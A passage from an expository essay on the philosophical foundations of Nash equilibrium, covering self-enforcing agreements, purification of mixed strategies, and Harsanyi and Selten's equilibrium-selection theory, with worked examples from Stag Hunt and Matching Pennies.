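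The appeal to intelligent egoists is weaker because it concerns what people do, while the dispute was about what ideally rational players should do. The pair that Dresher and Flood tested in 1950 often cooperated, but a defender of Harsanyi can reply that they were not egoists or did not play especially intelligently.

Cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma is dangerous because someone who cooperates with a defector gets 0. But equilibrium strategies can be dangerous too, and under Harsanyi's own maximin postulate, B should avoid her equilibrium strategy in the lopsided Matching Pennies. A could then gain by departing from the strategy the theory recommended to him, so an argument from incentives counts against the version of the theory that contained this postulate.

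If Harsanyi was right about the Implication Principle and all three objections, he defeated McClennen's criticisms and showed that rational players choose best replies. It still wouldn't follow that a unique rational solution exists. A player who picks Top in the three-by-three game because he expects Left is an intelligent egoist who takes his payoffs at face value. He doesn't rely on McClennen's alternative concept of rationality, so Harsanyi's objections to that concept don't apply to him. Because McClennen proposed a replacement for orthodox rationality, Harsanyi could attack that replacement, which was easier than closing the gap in his own argument.

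### Would rational players keep an agreement?

In 2000 the philosopher Mathias Risse reviewed six arguments for playing equilibrium strategies in a game played only once, and concluded that each either fails or has very limited scope. One of the best known is that an equilibrium is a self-enforcing agreement. Suppose the players can talk beforehand but can't sign a contract. Equilibria are then the only agreements that no player can gain by breaking while the others keep them.

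This is true by definition if "self-enforcing" means that no player gains by breaking an agreement that the others keep. It becomes a claim about rationality only if we add that rational players will keep all such agreements and no others. Risse denied this with an example, reported in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which A and B have agreed that each will play Keep.

| | B: Break | B: Keep |
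|---|---|---|
| **A: Break** | 0, 0 | 4, 2 |
| **A: Keep** | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |

The agreement isn't an equilibrium, because each player would get 4 instead of 3 by being the only one to break it. But both can see this, and if both break it, they will get nothing. Keeping it guarantees each of them at least 2. Risse thought that this security, combined with the fact that they had agreed, might be enough to make them keep the agreement. He concluded that an agreement can enforce itself without being an equilibrium.

 

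The example has a weakness, because A has reason to keep the agreement only if he thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that B will break it. If A thinks B will keep it with probability q, he expects 4q from Break and 2(1 − q) + 3q = 2 + q from Keep, so Keep is better only if q is below 2/3. Two people who trusted each other to keep the agreement would therefore both break it. And if each worked out that the other was going to keep it out of fear, each would then have reason to break it.

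Risse could reply that the players' promise is itself a reason to keep the agreement. Harsanyi's point about payoffs is a good answer, because if A cares about keeping his word, the 4 in the table should be lower. The example shows that a cautious person might keep an agreement that isn't an equilibrium, but not that two rational people could rely on each other to do so.

There are better reasons to doubt the argument from agreements. Most obviously, it doesn't apply to players who have never spoken. Even agreeing on an equilibrium may not be enough, since Hillas and Kohlberg, as well as Catonini (2019), note that the game theorist Robert Aumann questioned whether talk can secure one. Van Damme also separates the question of which agreements are self-enforcing from the questions of how players reach an agreement and which one they will choose, so answering the first leaves the other two open.

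Catonini (2018), in *Self-Enforcing Agreements and Forward Induction Reasoning*, studies which agreements rational players would believe and keep in games that may have several stages. An agreement can affect what players do only by changing what they believe, so he asks whether each player can believe in the agreement while also believing that the other is rational and believes in it too, and so on.

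For two players, Catonini proves that an agreement can secure an outcome exactly when the outcome comes from an equilibrium that meets two further conditions. The strategies must survive the players' reasoning about each other's rationality, and every best reply to the other player's strategy must lead to the same outcome. In Stag Hunt, hunting stag together and hunting hare together both qualify, but no cell of the lopsided Matching Pennies does. This supports equilibrium, because Catonini derives it from what the players believe instead of assuming it. But the players' shared expectation comes from the agreement, whereas the argument from a unique theory needed it as an assumption.

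In games with several stages, his results differ from the equilibria that theorists usually recommend. Suppose Ann and Bob face the same task in each of two periods. If both work, each gets 2. If only one works, the worker gets 1 and the other gets 3. If neither works, each gets 0. They agree that Ann alone will work in the first period and Bob alone in the second, for a total of 4 each, but they don't discuss what happens if someone breaks the agreement. What they agree to do in each period is an equilibrium for that period.

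Bob can nevertheless upset the agreement by working in the first period as well. Ann sees that he can gain from this only if he means to do nothing in the second period, so she expects him to do nothing, and her best reply is to work. Bob ends up with 2 + 3 = 5. Since Ann can foresee this, she can't believe in the agreement from the start.

In another of Catonini's examples, the players can secure an outcome that the usual theory rules out. Selten proposed that an equilibrium should be subgame perfect, meaning that the players' strategies also form an equilibrium in every part of the game that is itself a game. Ann and Bob agree on a pair of actions that gives each of them a payoff of 3. If Bob alone breaks the agreement, they play a second game, whose only equilibrium gives him an expected payoff of 3.5. A theorist who requires subgame perfection therefore predicts that the agreement will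 fail and each player will get 2.

But Ann can threaten to respond with an action that leaves Bob with at most 2. If he breaks the agreement anyway, she can conclude that he didn't believe the threat and is about to act accordingly. Carrying out the threat is her best reply to that action. Bob can anticipate this, so he has reason to keep the agreement.

### Can a player's reasons stay hidden?

The argument from the transparency of reasons, associated with A. K. Bjerring and Michael Bacharach, rests on the idea that players who never talk might still be able to work out each other's reasons. If A has a conclusive reason to play Top, then B, who is just as rational and knows the game, can discover that reason. She will expect Top and play Right, and A will get 0. So A's reason was not conclusive. Only reasons for equilibrium strategies remain conclusive once the other player discovers them.

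As this argument shows, the loop that led A to play Top is odd because A was counting on B to be wrong about him. He expected her to play Left because he thought she expected him to play Bottom. He can't count on that mistake if rational players can always see each other's reasons.

However, B can discover A's reason only if A has one that singles out an action. If the theory of rationality permits all three rows and A plays Top on a hunch, B can reconstruct all of A's reasoning and still not know what A will do. Transparency rules out bad reasons, but it doesn't guarantee that there is a good one. Cubitt and Sugden (2014), in *Common reasoning in games*, report that Bacharach himself questioned in 1987 whether players' own reasoning can always justify equilibrium play, even in games with a unique equilibrium. In Cubitt and Sugden's own model, players can sometimes show that a strategy is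 rationally permissible and sometimes that it isn't, but for some strategies they can't show either.

A defender might argue that A can work out B's reasoning himself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1996 argument by Hans Jørgen Jacobsen, in which a player imagines himself in both positions. In each, he rationally chooses a strategy and forms a conjecture about the other player. He also assumes that his opponent is like him and would choose what he would in her place. Jacobsen proves that the player's strategy and his conjecture about his opponent then form an equilibrium. In the three-by-three game, this reasoning leads A to choose Middle.

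Pelosse (2012), in *Ontological Foundation of Nash Equilibrium*, reaches a similar result for players who start with no beliefs. He compares a player to someone sitting in two transparent cubicles at once, one for her own decision and one for everyone else's. She can work out what is rational in each cubicle only by looking into the other, and the two answers are consistent only at an equilibrium.

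Both results concern a single player's reasoning. In Stag Hunt, A could settle on both players hunting stag while B settles on both hunting hare, and they would again fail to coordinate. Pelosse accepts that the players reach an equilibrium only if they have all settled on the same one.

The philosopher Isaac Levi raised a different difficulty that applies even when there is only one equilibrium. When A imagines being B, he has to predict what A will do, which means predicting his own choice while he is still making it. Levi argued that nobody can do this, because if A already knows what he will choose, he has nothing left to deliberate about. A defender could say that A is only supposing he will make a certain choice, to see whether he would still want to make it if B expected it. This seems a reasonable way to deliberate, but it shows only that Middle would pass the test. A still needs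 a reason to think that B is applying the same test and will act on the result.

### Regret and missing probabilities

Some people find equilibrium attractive because no player regrets her choice of strategy once all the strategies are revealed. It therefore seems that a rational player who wants to avoid regret should play her part in an equilibrium.

Players cannot be sure of avoiding regret by playing their part in an equilibrium, because they control only their own choices. A will regret hunting stag if B hunts hare, although hunting stag belongs to an equilibrium. He will also regret hunting hare if B hunts stag, because he could have had 4 instead of 3. Regret is also a poor test of whether a choice was rational. Someone who rightly turns down a bad bet may still be sorry if it would have won.

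If A already knew what B would do, avoiding regret would mean choosing a best reply, and the argument would be sound. But it would then rely again on the unique, known solution from step 3.

Another argument Risse rejected is that a player can't maximise expected payoff in the ordinary way, and so needs a different rule, because the description of a game contains no probabilities for the other players' choices. But a probability in decision theory can be just a person's degree of confidence, and A can be 70% confident that B will hunt stag without any statistics about hunters. Even for a player who had no idea what the others would do, the cautious choice, the maximin strategy, would be at least as natural as the equilibrium strategy, and in the lopsided Matching Pennies the two differ for B.

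That game is also awkward for the argument from regret. In every cell of the table, one player gets 0 and would have done better by showing the other side of the coin. So one player will regret their choice once the coins are shown, even if both followed their equilibrium strategies.

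## Why would a rational player randomise?

In the only equilibrium of the lopsided Matching Pennies, each player shows heads with probability 1/3. Sugden suggests they could do this by rolling a die and showing heads on a one or a two.

Suppose A has a die and is confident that B will roll hers, and so choose heads with probability 1/3 and tails with probability 2/3. A gets 2 if they both choose heads and 1 if they both choose tails, so his expected payoff is 2/3 whichever he chooses. He therefore has no reason to roll his die or, if he does roll it, to act on the result.

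The same problem arises in every mixed equilibrium. The expected payoff of a mixture is an average of the expected payoffs of the actions in it, so it can't be higher than the best of them, and it equals the best only if all the actions have the same expected payoff. Sugden concludes that A could not hold any belief that would make 1/3 the uniquely rational probability. Even if A thinks B will show heads with probability exactly 1/3, he can do whatever he likes.

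This makes mixed equilibria look unstable. A would lose nothing by always showing heads, as long as B kept rolling her die. But if B realised A was doing this, she would always show tails. A's use of 1/3 serves only to keep B indifferent, and van Damme asks why a player would want to do that. The argument from a unique theory required only that players have no reason to depart from the strategies the theory names. A mixed equilibrium meets that requirement, but it gives them no reason to comply either. Harsanyi couldn't leave such equilibria out of his theory, because this game has no other kind.

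### Staying unpredictable

The traditional reason for randomising is to stop an opponent from predicting your choice. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, accept that poker players bluff at random and that governments audit taxpayers at random. But a tax authority is not indifferent between audit rates, because it wants taxpayers to know the rate and the rate affects how honest they are. In Matching Pennies, by contrast, the players choose at the same time, so A's choice can't influence B's. Osborne and Rubinstein think a child playing the game is usually guessing what the other child will do, or trying to mislead them.

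Spohn rejects the appeal to secrecy for games played once. B cannot observe A's choice before making her own, so A has nothing to hide. If they were to play again, randomising now might make A harder to predict later, but that doesn't show what he should do in a single game.

The appeal to secrecy works better if A thinks there is some chance of being found out. Suppose B might discover A's strategy before she chooses, though not how his die will land. If he always shows heads and she finds out, she will show tails and he will get 0. If he shows heads with probability 1/3, he expects 2/3 whatever she does. So if he would otherwise be indifferent, even a tiny chance of discovery gives him a reason to roll the die. Reny and Robson (2004), in *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, develop this idea for two-person games in which each player privately assigns a probability to being found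 out. They prove that the equilibria of almost all such games can be approximated by ones in which nearly every player has a strict reason for their choice. But strangers who choose at the same moment may reasonably put the chance of discovery at zero, and then they no longer have this reason to randomise.

### Small private differences

Harsanyi's 1973 answer is based on the fact that the payoffs in a table are only approximate, because a person's mood, tastes and circumstances vary slightly from moment to moment. When choosing, each player knows their own exact payoffs but only the probabilities of the other players' possible payoffs. This answer doesn't depend on opponents finding out what a player plans to do.

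Suppose we add a small private term to each player's payoff from showing heads, x for A and y for B. The terms are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between −e and e.

| | B: Heads | B: Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **A: Heads** | 2 + x, y | x, 2 |
| **A: Tails** | 0, 1 + y | 1, 0 |

If A thinks B will show heads with probability q, he expects 2q + x from heads and 1 − q from tails. He should therefore show heads whenever x is above 1 − 3q. If B thinks A will show heads with probability p, she expects 1 − p + y from heads and 2p from tails, so she should show heads whenever y is above 3p − 1.

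These cut-offs determine how often each player shows heads. The chance that x is above a cut-off c is (e − c)/(2e), and the same is true of y. In equilibrium each player is right about the other's probability, so

p = (e − 1 + 3q)/(2e) and q = (e + 1 − 3p)/(2e).

Solving the two equations gives

p = (3 + e + 2e²)/(9 + 4e²) and q = (3 − e + 2e²)/(9 + 4e²).

Both probabilities tend to 1/3 as e shrinks to zero.

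| e | A shows heads if x is above | B shows heads if y is above | Probability of heads for A | Probability of heads for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.035 | 0.345 | 0.323 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.0034 | 0.334 | 0.332 |

Neither player randomises in this version of the game. Suppose e is 0.1 and A's private term x is 0.05. He expects 0.696 from heads and 0.677 from tails, so he shows heads. He would be indifferent only if x fell exactly on the cut-off, which has probability zero. But B can't see x, so she assigns probability 0.345 to his showing heads.

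### The theorem and its exceptions

Harsanyi proved that this works for almost all games. In van Damme's version of the theorem, every payoff in the table gets a small random disturbance. The disturbances of different players must be independent, and each player's must follow a smooth probability distribution that covers every small value around zero. If the original game is regular, a condition explained below, and the disturbances are small enough, the new game has exactly one equilibrium close to each equilibrium of the original, and no others. In all of them the players can use pure strategies, meaning that they never randomise. As the disturbances shrink to zero, the probabilities of the players' actions converge to those of the original equilibria, a result game theorists call purification.

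The result doesn't depend on the exact shape of the distributions. If A's private term were more likely to be near zero than near the extremes, his cut-off would move, but he would still show heads with probability close to 1/3 when the disturbances were small.

A game is regular if all its equilibria are regular. Roughly, an equilibrium is regular if a slight change in the payoffs moves it only slightly, instead of making it vanish or split in two. The precise condition is that a certain determinant, calculated from the equations that define the equilibrium, is not zero. If we chose the payoffs in a table at random from a continuous range, the chance of getting an irregular game would be zero.

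Irregular games are easy to construct, however. Suppose two partners each get 1 if both sign a contract and 0 otherwise. Both refusing is an equilibrium, because neither gains by signing alone. Then add small disturbances that are as likely to favour signing as refusing. A partner who is sure the other will refuse gets 0 from the contract either way, so the disturbance decides her choice and she signs about half the time. That gives the other partner a good reason to sign, so the new game has no equilibrium close to both refusing. If refusing had paid 0.01 instead of 0, both refusing would have survived sufficiently small disturbances.

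Games with several stages are a more serious exception. Two strategies in such a game often differ only in what a player would do at a point that play never reaches, so their payoffs are exactly equal. Van Damme notes that these games are generally not regular when written as a table, and that little is known about how far Harsanyi's theorem extends to them.

In 1998 the economist V. Bhaskar gave an example of a mixed equilibrium that can't be purified. Each generation has two units of food when young and none when old, and food doesn't keep. Everyone would prefer to give one unit to the old now and receive one later, but the young can see only whether the previous generation gave. In one equilibrium, the young give if the previous generation did, and otherwise randomise. What they will receive later depends on what they do now, not on what the previous generation did. Someone who leans even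 slightly towards giving or keeping will therefore do the same thing whether or not the previous generation gave. Nobody then punishes a generation for keeping its food, so the main reason to give disappears.

Where the theorem applies, it applies to every equilibrium. In Stag Hunt, both hunting stag and both hunting hare survive small disturbances, and so does the mixed equilibrium in which each hunts stag with probability 2/3. If we add a private term between −0.1 and 0.1 to each hunter's payoff from hunting stag, this probability becomes about 0.679. Purification therefore doesn't help the hunters choose among the three. Van Damme adds that the results are completely different if the players make noisy observations of the same payoffs instead of having independent disturbances, and that even some pure-strategy equilibria then disappear.

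### What the players must already know

Harsanyi's players must know how one another's private terms are distributed. Spohn compares this with a method in psychology that treats mental states as random variables. Finding the distributions is a well-known difficulty there, so the players would have to be better at it than professional psychologists. Treating the distributions as the players' own uncertainty about one another raises other problems. In a game with three or more players, everyone else would have to be uncertain about player A in exactly the same way, which would be mysterious. Even with two players, each would have to know the other's probabilities.

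A player who is wrong about the distribution of the disturbances can be badly wrong about the other's behaviour, even though the result is the same for every distribution when the disturbances are small. Suppose e is 0.1 and A becomes slightly fonder of heads, so that x now lies between −0.05 and 0.15, but neither player's expectations about the other have changed. A's cut-off is still 0.031, so he shows heads with probability of almost 0.6 instead of 0.345. If B knew this, she would always show tails, so a change of 0.05 in A's payoffs has upset the equilibrium.

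Osborne and Rubinstein similarly object to explaining mixed strategies by private information that doesn't affect payoffs. If a manager's decisions depend on what he had for breakfast, a change in the price of eggs could change how often he makes each decision, and then his competitors' beliefs about him would be wrong. They also find it hard to accept that people deliberately base their choices on something irrelevant. Harsanyi avoids the second objection because the private terms in his model affect payoffs, although they matter less as they shrink.

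His theorem also assumes equilibrium in the disturbed game. When e is 0.1, A's private term affects his choice only if he thinks B's probability of showing heads is between 0.3 and about 0.367. When e is 0.01, that range narrows to between 0.33 and about 0.337. So the smaller the disturbances, the more accurate his belief about B has to be.

A player who is sure what the other will do gains at least 1 by choosing the right action, and a private term of at most 0.1 can't outweigh that. The loop of beliefs that could justify any action in the original game can therefore do the same in the disturbed one. Harsanyi explained how equilibrium play could look random, but he didn't show that rational players would reach an equilibrium.

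A large population might reach an equilibrium through experience. *Learning Purified Mixed Equilibria* examines this for people whose payoffs differ slightly, and finds that an equilibrium's stability often depends on how those differences are distributed. The shape of the distribution may therefore affect whether the population reaches an equilibrium, even though it doesn't matter for Harsanyi's theorem.

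Sugden objects that Harsanyi avoids the problem by refusing to accept that the payoffs in the original table could be the real ones. This seems reasonable as an account of how people behave, since nobody's tastes are perfectly fixed. But Harsanyi wanted a theory for every game, including one whose payoffs are exactly as stated, and the players in that game still have no reason to roll the die.

### Mixed strategies as beliefs

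The other answer, given by Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, is that each player chooses a definite action, and the probabilities in a mixed strategy describe the other players' uncertainty about which one it will be. They trace this view to Harsanyi's 1973 work, in which B's belief about A plays the same role, but their version doesn't require disturbances to the payoffs.

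On this reading, the equilibrium of Matching Pennies is a pair of conjectures. A thinks B will show heads with probability 1/3, and B thinks the same about A. The conjectures are in equilibrium because each player expects the other to choose only best replies to the other's own conjecture. This removes the original objection, because the equilibrium does not restrict how A chooses between two equally good actions, and he can therefore show heads on a whim.

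The belief reading also makes the theory's predictions much weaker. Osborne and Rubinstein point out that the only prediction is that each player will choose some best reply to the equilibrium beliefs. In Matching Pennies, both actions are best replies for both players, so any of the four outcomes is possible. A thousand pairs of players all showing heads would be consistent with the theory, but practically impossible in Harsanyi's disturbed game. The belief reading is no more useful as advice, because A learns only that heads and tails are equally good.

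It is also unclear why B's conjecture should be 1/3. If A is indifferent and chooses on a whim, B might reasonably think heads and tails are equally likely. She would then show tails, and if A expected that, he would show tails as well. We can rule out her conjecture by insisting that the players' beliefs form an equilibrium, but equilibrium is what we were trying to justify. Dekel and Siniscalchi (2015), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, say that the assumptions about belief needed for equilibrium are often too strong to justify it.

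Robert Aumann tried to derive the right conjectures from rationality and a common prior, the assumption that players' beliefs differ only because they have different information. Sugden found the result astounding. If A is indifferent, something other than his payoffs must settle what he does, presumably some psychological impulse. B must then believe that the impulse to show heads has a probability of exactly 1/3, although the argument includes nothing about psychology. Harsanyi's private term at least provides such an impulse, and his cut-offs explain why it would lead A to show heads about a third of the time. But the explanation works only if A already expects B to use her equilibrium cut-off.

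## If a game has several equilibria, can reason pick one?

Even if rational players must end up at an equilibrium, a hunter in Stag Hunt who knows this still can't tell whether the other will hunt stag or hare, because the game has three equilibria. The argument for equilibrium depends on the players knowing a single solution. Harsanyi therefore needed a theory that selects one equilibrium in every game.

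Harsanyi also limited what could count as a reason for selecting an equilibrium. According to van Damme, the theory Harsanyi built with Selten makes the solution depend only on the mathematical structure of the game, not the setting in which people play it. They called this the assumption of endogenous expectations. It rules out using the sign on Schelling's blackboard or a local custom about hunting as a reason to select an equilibrium.

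The assumption has an awkward consequence for the two friends choosing between a concert and a film. Suppose that if they meet, the one who prefers that event gets 3 and the other gets 1, and if they miss each other, both get 0. Their positions are alike, so the solution must treat them alike. The only equilibrium that does so is the mixed one, in which each goes to their own favourite with probability 3/4. They then miss each other five times out of eight, and each has an expected payoff of 3/4, which is less than the 1 that the less favoured friend would get if they always went to the same event.

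### The tracing procedure

Harsanyi proposed a general method for selecting one equilibrium in 1975. The players start with initial beliefs about one another, which they all compute from the game in the same way. They then revise these beliefs continuously until they reach an equilibrium. Harsanyi described this as "an intellectual process of convergent expectations" (quoted in Pacuit, *Dynamic Models of Rational Deliberation in Games*).

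The procedure uses a series of artificial games, numbered by a variable t that runs from 0 to 1. Write p₋ᵢ for the initial beliefs about everyone except player i. In game t, player i's payoff is

t·uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) + (1 − t)·uᵢ(sᵢ, p₋ᵢ).

At t = 0, each player chooses a best reply to the initial beliefs alone. At t = 1, they play the real game. For almost all initial beliefs, a single path of equilibria connects t = 0 to t = 1, and the equilibrium at the end of the path is the solution.

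In Stag Hunt, suppose the initial beliefs are that A will hunt stag with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.9. A hunter should hunt stag only if the other will do so with probability above 2/3, so at first A plans to hunt stag and B plans to hunt hare. Each hunter gives weight t to the other's current plan and 1 − t to the initial belief, and t rises from 0. A expects 3.6(1 − t) from Stag and 2t + 2.9(1 − t) from Hare, which are equal when t is about 0.26. B expects 4t + 2(1 − t) from Stag and 3t + 2.5(1 − t) from Hare, which are equal when t is 1/3. A reaches its switching point first and changes to Hare. That gives B more reason to hunt hare, and neither changes again.

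Slightly more optimistic beliefs lead to the opposite result.

| Initial probability that A hunts stag | Initial probability that B hunts stag | First to switch | Both end up hunting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | A, at t ≈ 0.26 | Hare |
| 0.6 | 0.95 | B, at t ≈ 0.17 | Stag |

The procedure resembles Zeuthen's rule for bargaining. In the first row, A's initial plan is better for him by 0.7 if the initial beliefs are right but worse by 2 if B actually hunts hare, a ratio of 0.35. B's plan is better for her by 0.5 if the initial beliefs are right but worse by 1 if A actually hunts stag, a ratio of 0.5. The player with the lower ratio concedes.

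The hunters end up at Stag if both initial probabilities are above 2/3, and at Hare if both are below it. One-sixth of all possible pairs of initial probabilities lead to Stag.

Occasionally the path branches. If the initial probabilities are 0.5 for A and 1 for B, both hunters want to switch at t = 1/3, and the path then leads to all three equilibria. For such cases Harsanyi proposed a second version, the logarithmic tracing procedure, which adds a small term to the payoffs that makes players give every action some probability. In this example, it leads to the mixed equilibrium. Van Damme reports that in 1991 Schanuel and colleagues found difficulties in Harsanyi's construction and showed how to avoid them. Both versions can also be used to compute equilibria, which is less controversial, and *A Sequence-Form Characterization and Differentiable Path-Following Method for Computing Normal-Form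 Perfect Equilibria* (2025) extends them to games with several stages.

### Risk dominance

Harsanyi and Selten explain where the initial beliefs should come from in their definition of risk dominance. Of two equilibria, the risk-dominant one is the safer choice for players who don't know which of the two to expect.

For each equilibrium in a two-by-two game, we calculate what each player would lose by being the only one to depart from it, and multiply the two losses. The equilibrium with the larger product risk-dominates the other. Each hunter would lose 1 by departing from Stag and 2 by departing from Hare, so Hare risk-dominates Stag by 4 to 1.

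Multiplying losses may look arbitrary, but Harsanyi and Selten derived it from four axioms for two-by-two games with two pure equilibria in which every departure is costly:

- Completeness: either one equilibrium risk-dominates the other, or neither dominates.
- Symmetry: if the players' positions are alike and each prefers a different equilibrium, neither dominates.
- Best-reply invariance: if two games have the same best replies to every belief, the comparison comes out the same in both.
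- Monotonicity: if an equilibrium dominates or ties, and one player's payoff from it rises while all other payoffs stay the same, it dominates.

The proof uses the fact that best replies in such a game depend only on how confident each player must be that the other will play a given equilibrium before joining in. When the players' positions are alike and their preferences opposed, the two required probabilities add up to 1, so by symmetry neither equilibrium dominates when the sum is 1. Monotonicity then implies that an equilibrium dominates when its sum is below 1. The sum is 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3 for Stag and 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 for Hare, so Hare dominates.

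For larger games, Harsanyi and Selten defined risk dominance with the tracing procedure. Each player first assumes that the others already know which of the two equilibria is the solution. In the stag hunt, A assigns probability z to Stag being the solution and hunts stag if z is above 2/3. B doesn't know z, so she treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely and concludes that A will hunt stag with probability 1/3. A reasons in the same way about B. Starting from these probabilities, the procedure ends at Hare, which is also the result of comparing the products of losses.

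### Why the 1988 theory chose Stag

Harsanyi and Selten (1988), in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, combined these ideas into a procedure for any game. Van Damme divides it into five steps:

1. Suppose that players make each possible mistake with the same tiny probability. Solve this version of the game, and see where the solution goes as the probability shrinks to zero.
2. If the game contains a group of players whose best replies don't depend on anyone outside it, solve that smaller game separately.
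3. Delete any action that is a best reply less widely than some other action, and merge actions that are duplicates of one another.
4. Find the smallest sets of strategies that contain every best reply to beliefs confined to the set. Trace a solution within each one, starting from equal probabilities, to get a list of candidates.
5. Compare the candidates by payoff dominance first and risk dominance second, and discard the weaker ones until one is left. If several remain tied, trace a new candidate from their average.

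In Stag Hunt, step 4 produces two candidates: both players hunt stag, or both hunt hare. Both players get more when they both hunt stag, so payoff dominance selects that equilibrium and risk dominance is not applied.

The theory also reproduces some of Harsanyi's earlier results. If two bargainers get nothing unless they name the same agreement, the solution is the agreement with the highest product of payoffs, which is Nash's bargaining solution. If two players with payoffs proportional to money divide a dollar and one has an outside option worth α dollars, that player gets √α dollars or 50 cents, whichever is larger. An outside option of 36 cents therefore raises the player's share to 60 cents, while one of 20 cents leaves it at 50 cents.

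Putting payoff dominance first is harder to defend. Harsanyi and Selten assumed that rational players can rely on one another's collective rationality, but this assumption conflicts with one of their own axioms for risk dominance. Suppose we subtract 3 from each hunter's payoff whenever the other hunts stag.

| | B: Stag | B: Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A: Stag** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A: Hare** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

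Neither hunter can control what the other does, so the deduction doesn't change the best reply to any belief. But both hunters now do better if they both choose Hare than if they both choose Stag, so the 1988 theory selects Hare. Aumann and Sorin (1989) discuss a game with exactly these payoffs, and write that "nothing seems more obvious" than that rational, self-seeking players should aim for the outcome that gives them 2 each. If the best replies alone make that right, the hunters should choose Hare in the original game as well. To justify Stag there, we have to say that players should care about what they can achieve together, as later theories of team reasoning do.

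### Talking first

Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that agreeing to hunt stag need not help the hunters solve their problem. If A intends to hunt stag, he wants B to do so too, because he will get 4 instead of 0. If he intends to hunt hare, he still wants her to hunt stag, because he will get 3 instead of 2. So he will propose hunting stag whatever he intends to do, and B learns nothing about his intentions from the proposal.

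The argument depends on the payoffs. In the table with the deduction, a hunter who intends to hunt hare wants the other to do the same, so a proposal to hunt stag would be good evidence that the proposer will hunt stag. Even in the original game, the hunters might treat an agreement as one of Schelling's clues and both follow it. But Harsanyi and Selten had excluded such clues. They conceded in the postscript to their book that "free communication among the players in itself might not help", and that payoff dominance has to be part of the players' concept of rationality from the start.

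Seeing each other's preparations could work better than talking. Kuhle (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting*, lets each hunter see the other's equipment roughly, then call off the hunt and prepare again if he wishes. Suppose B normally prepares for hare but very rarely prepares for stag by mistake. If A can see her equipment clearly and loses little by waiting, his best strategy is to prepare for stag every time and wait until she appears to have done so too. Kuhle proves that if hunters make such mistakes, see each other's equipment clearly enough and lose little enough by waiting, they almost always end up hunting stag together. The result relies on each hunter being able to veto the hunt. If either can force it to go ahead without penalty, the other equilibria return.

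### Harsanyi's change of mind

Harsanyi (1995), in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, replaced the 1988 procedure. He proposed a way to measure the strength of each player's incentive to use each strategy, and used these measurements to estimate a theoretical probability that each equilibrium will emerge. The solution is the equilibrium with the highest probability. A companion paper, *A New Theory of Equilibrium Selection for Games with Incomplete Information*, followed the same year.

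Van Damme confirms that the new theory makes no use of payoff comparisons, but doesn't give Harsanyi's reason. The concession to Aumann suggests that he dropped them because payoff dominance had turned out to be an extra assumption that the players' individual reasoning didn't support. Risk dominance also had a technical problem. In games larger than two-by-two, comparing equilibria in pairs can produce a cycle, in which one dominates a second, the second a third, and the third the first. In 1995 Harsanyi instead compared all the equilibria at once to find the least risky. In Stag Hunt this is Hare, so his theory of what rational players should expect had reversed its answer for that game within seven years.

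### Doubts about the method

The solution depends heavily on the initial beliefs, as Harsanyi himself said in 1975. In risk dominance, they come from treating every value of z as equally likely. But B's ignorance of A's z is not a reason to think all values equally likely. If she thought hunters tended to be optimistic and gave each of them an initial probability of 0.7 of hunting stag, the procedure would end at Stag. With three or more players, Harsanyi and Selten have each player believe that all the others will play their parts in the same equilibrium, whereas Werner Güth argued in 1985 that a player should treat the others' choices as independent.

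It is also unclear why anyone would revise these beliefs as the procedure requires. Harsanyi called his approach Bayesian, but a Bayesian normally changes probabilities by conditionalisation. *Epistemic game theory and logic* describes conditionalisation as a response to new evidence, and the hunters observe nothing while t rises. Spohn, who argues from a strict Bayesian position, thought Harsanyi's work was closer in spirit to game theory than to decision theory.

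Harsanyi could reply that people can learn by thinking. *The tracing procedure*, a later paper whose subtitle calls the method "a self-correcting reasoning procedure", explains that a player's plan is always a best reply to their current expectations, which move gradually towards the others' actual plans. In the first example, A can work out that B plans to hunt hare, but it is then hard to see why he should still give any weight to the initial probability of 0.9 that she will hunt stag. If both hunters revised their beliefs fully and at once, A would switch to Hare and B to Stag, and at the next step both would switch back. Gradual revision avoids this, but nothing in the hunters' situation corresponds to t. Pacuit doubts that the theory is best understood as a model of deliberation, and discusses a rival model by the philosopher Brian Skyrms.

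How beliefs change can matter as much as where they start. Dong and Zhang (2026), in *Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games*, study a different path. At first the real payoffs have no weight, so players choose every action with equal probability. The payoffs then gradually come to outweigh a logarithmic term. Dong and Zhang consider games in which players get nothing unless they all choose the same action. They prove that, with two players, the path leads to the action with the largest sum of the square roots of the players' payoffs, provided only one action has that sum.

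Suppose going to the concert together gives one friend 16 and the other 1, while going to the film together gives each of them 5. The sum of square roots is 5 for the concert and about 4.47 for the film, so Dong and Zhang's path leads to the concert. Harsanyi's linear procedure leads to the film, even if it also starts from equal probabilities, because the friend who prefers the concert is the first to switch to the other's choice. Risk dominance also favours the film, because the product of the payoffs is 25 for the film and 16 for the concert. A player would need a reason beyond maximising expected payoff to follow one path rather than the other.

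Even the way we write down a game can change the solution. Van Damme describes a game in which player 2's choice matters only if player 1 makes one of two mistakes, and her best reply depends on which is more likely. If we list one mistake twice, as if it were two different actions, step 1 makes it twice as likely. Listing the other mistake twice instead gives the opposite recommendation. Step 3 merges duplicates, but only after step 1 has counted them as separate mistakes.

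### Can one answer fit every setting?

Endogenous expectations can also prevent players from drawing a natural inference. In the earlier example of the friends who get 3 and 1 when they meet, imagine that the one who prefers the concert could instead stay at home and get 2. Under Harsanyi and Selten's theory, going out is worth only 3/4 to him, so he should stay at home. If he goes out anyway, the theory requires his friend to treat this as a mistake. Yet she could reasonably conclude that he is going to the concert, since only meeting her there would give him more than 2.

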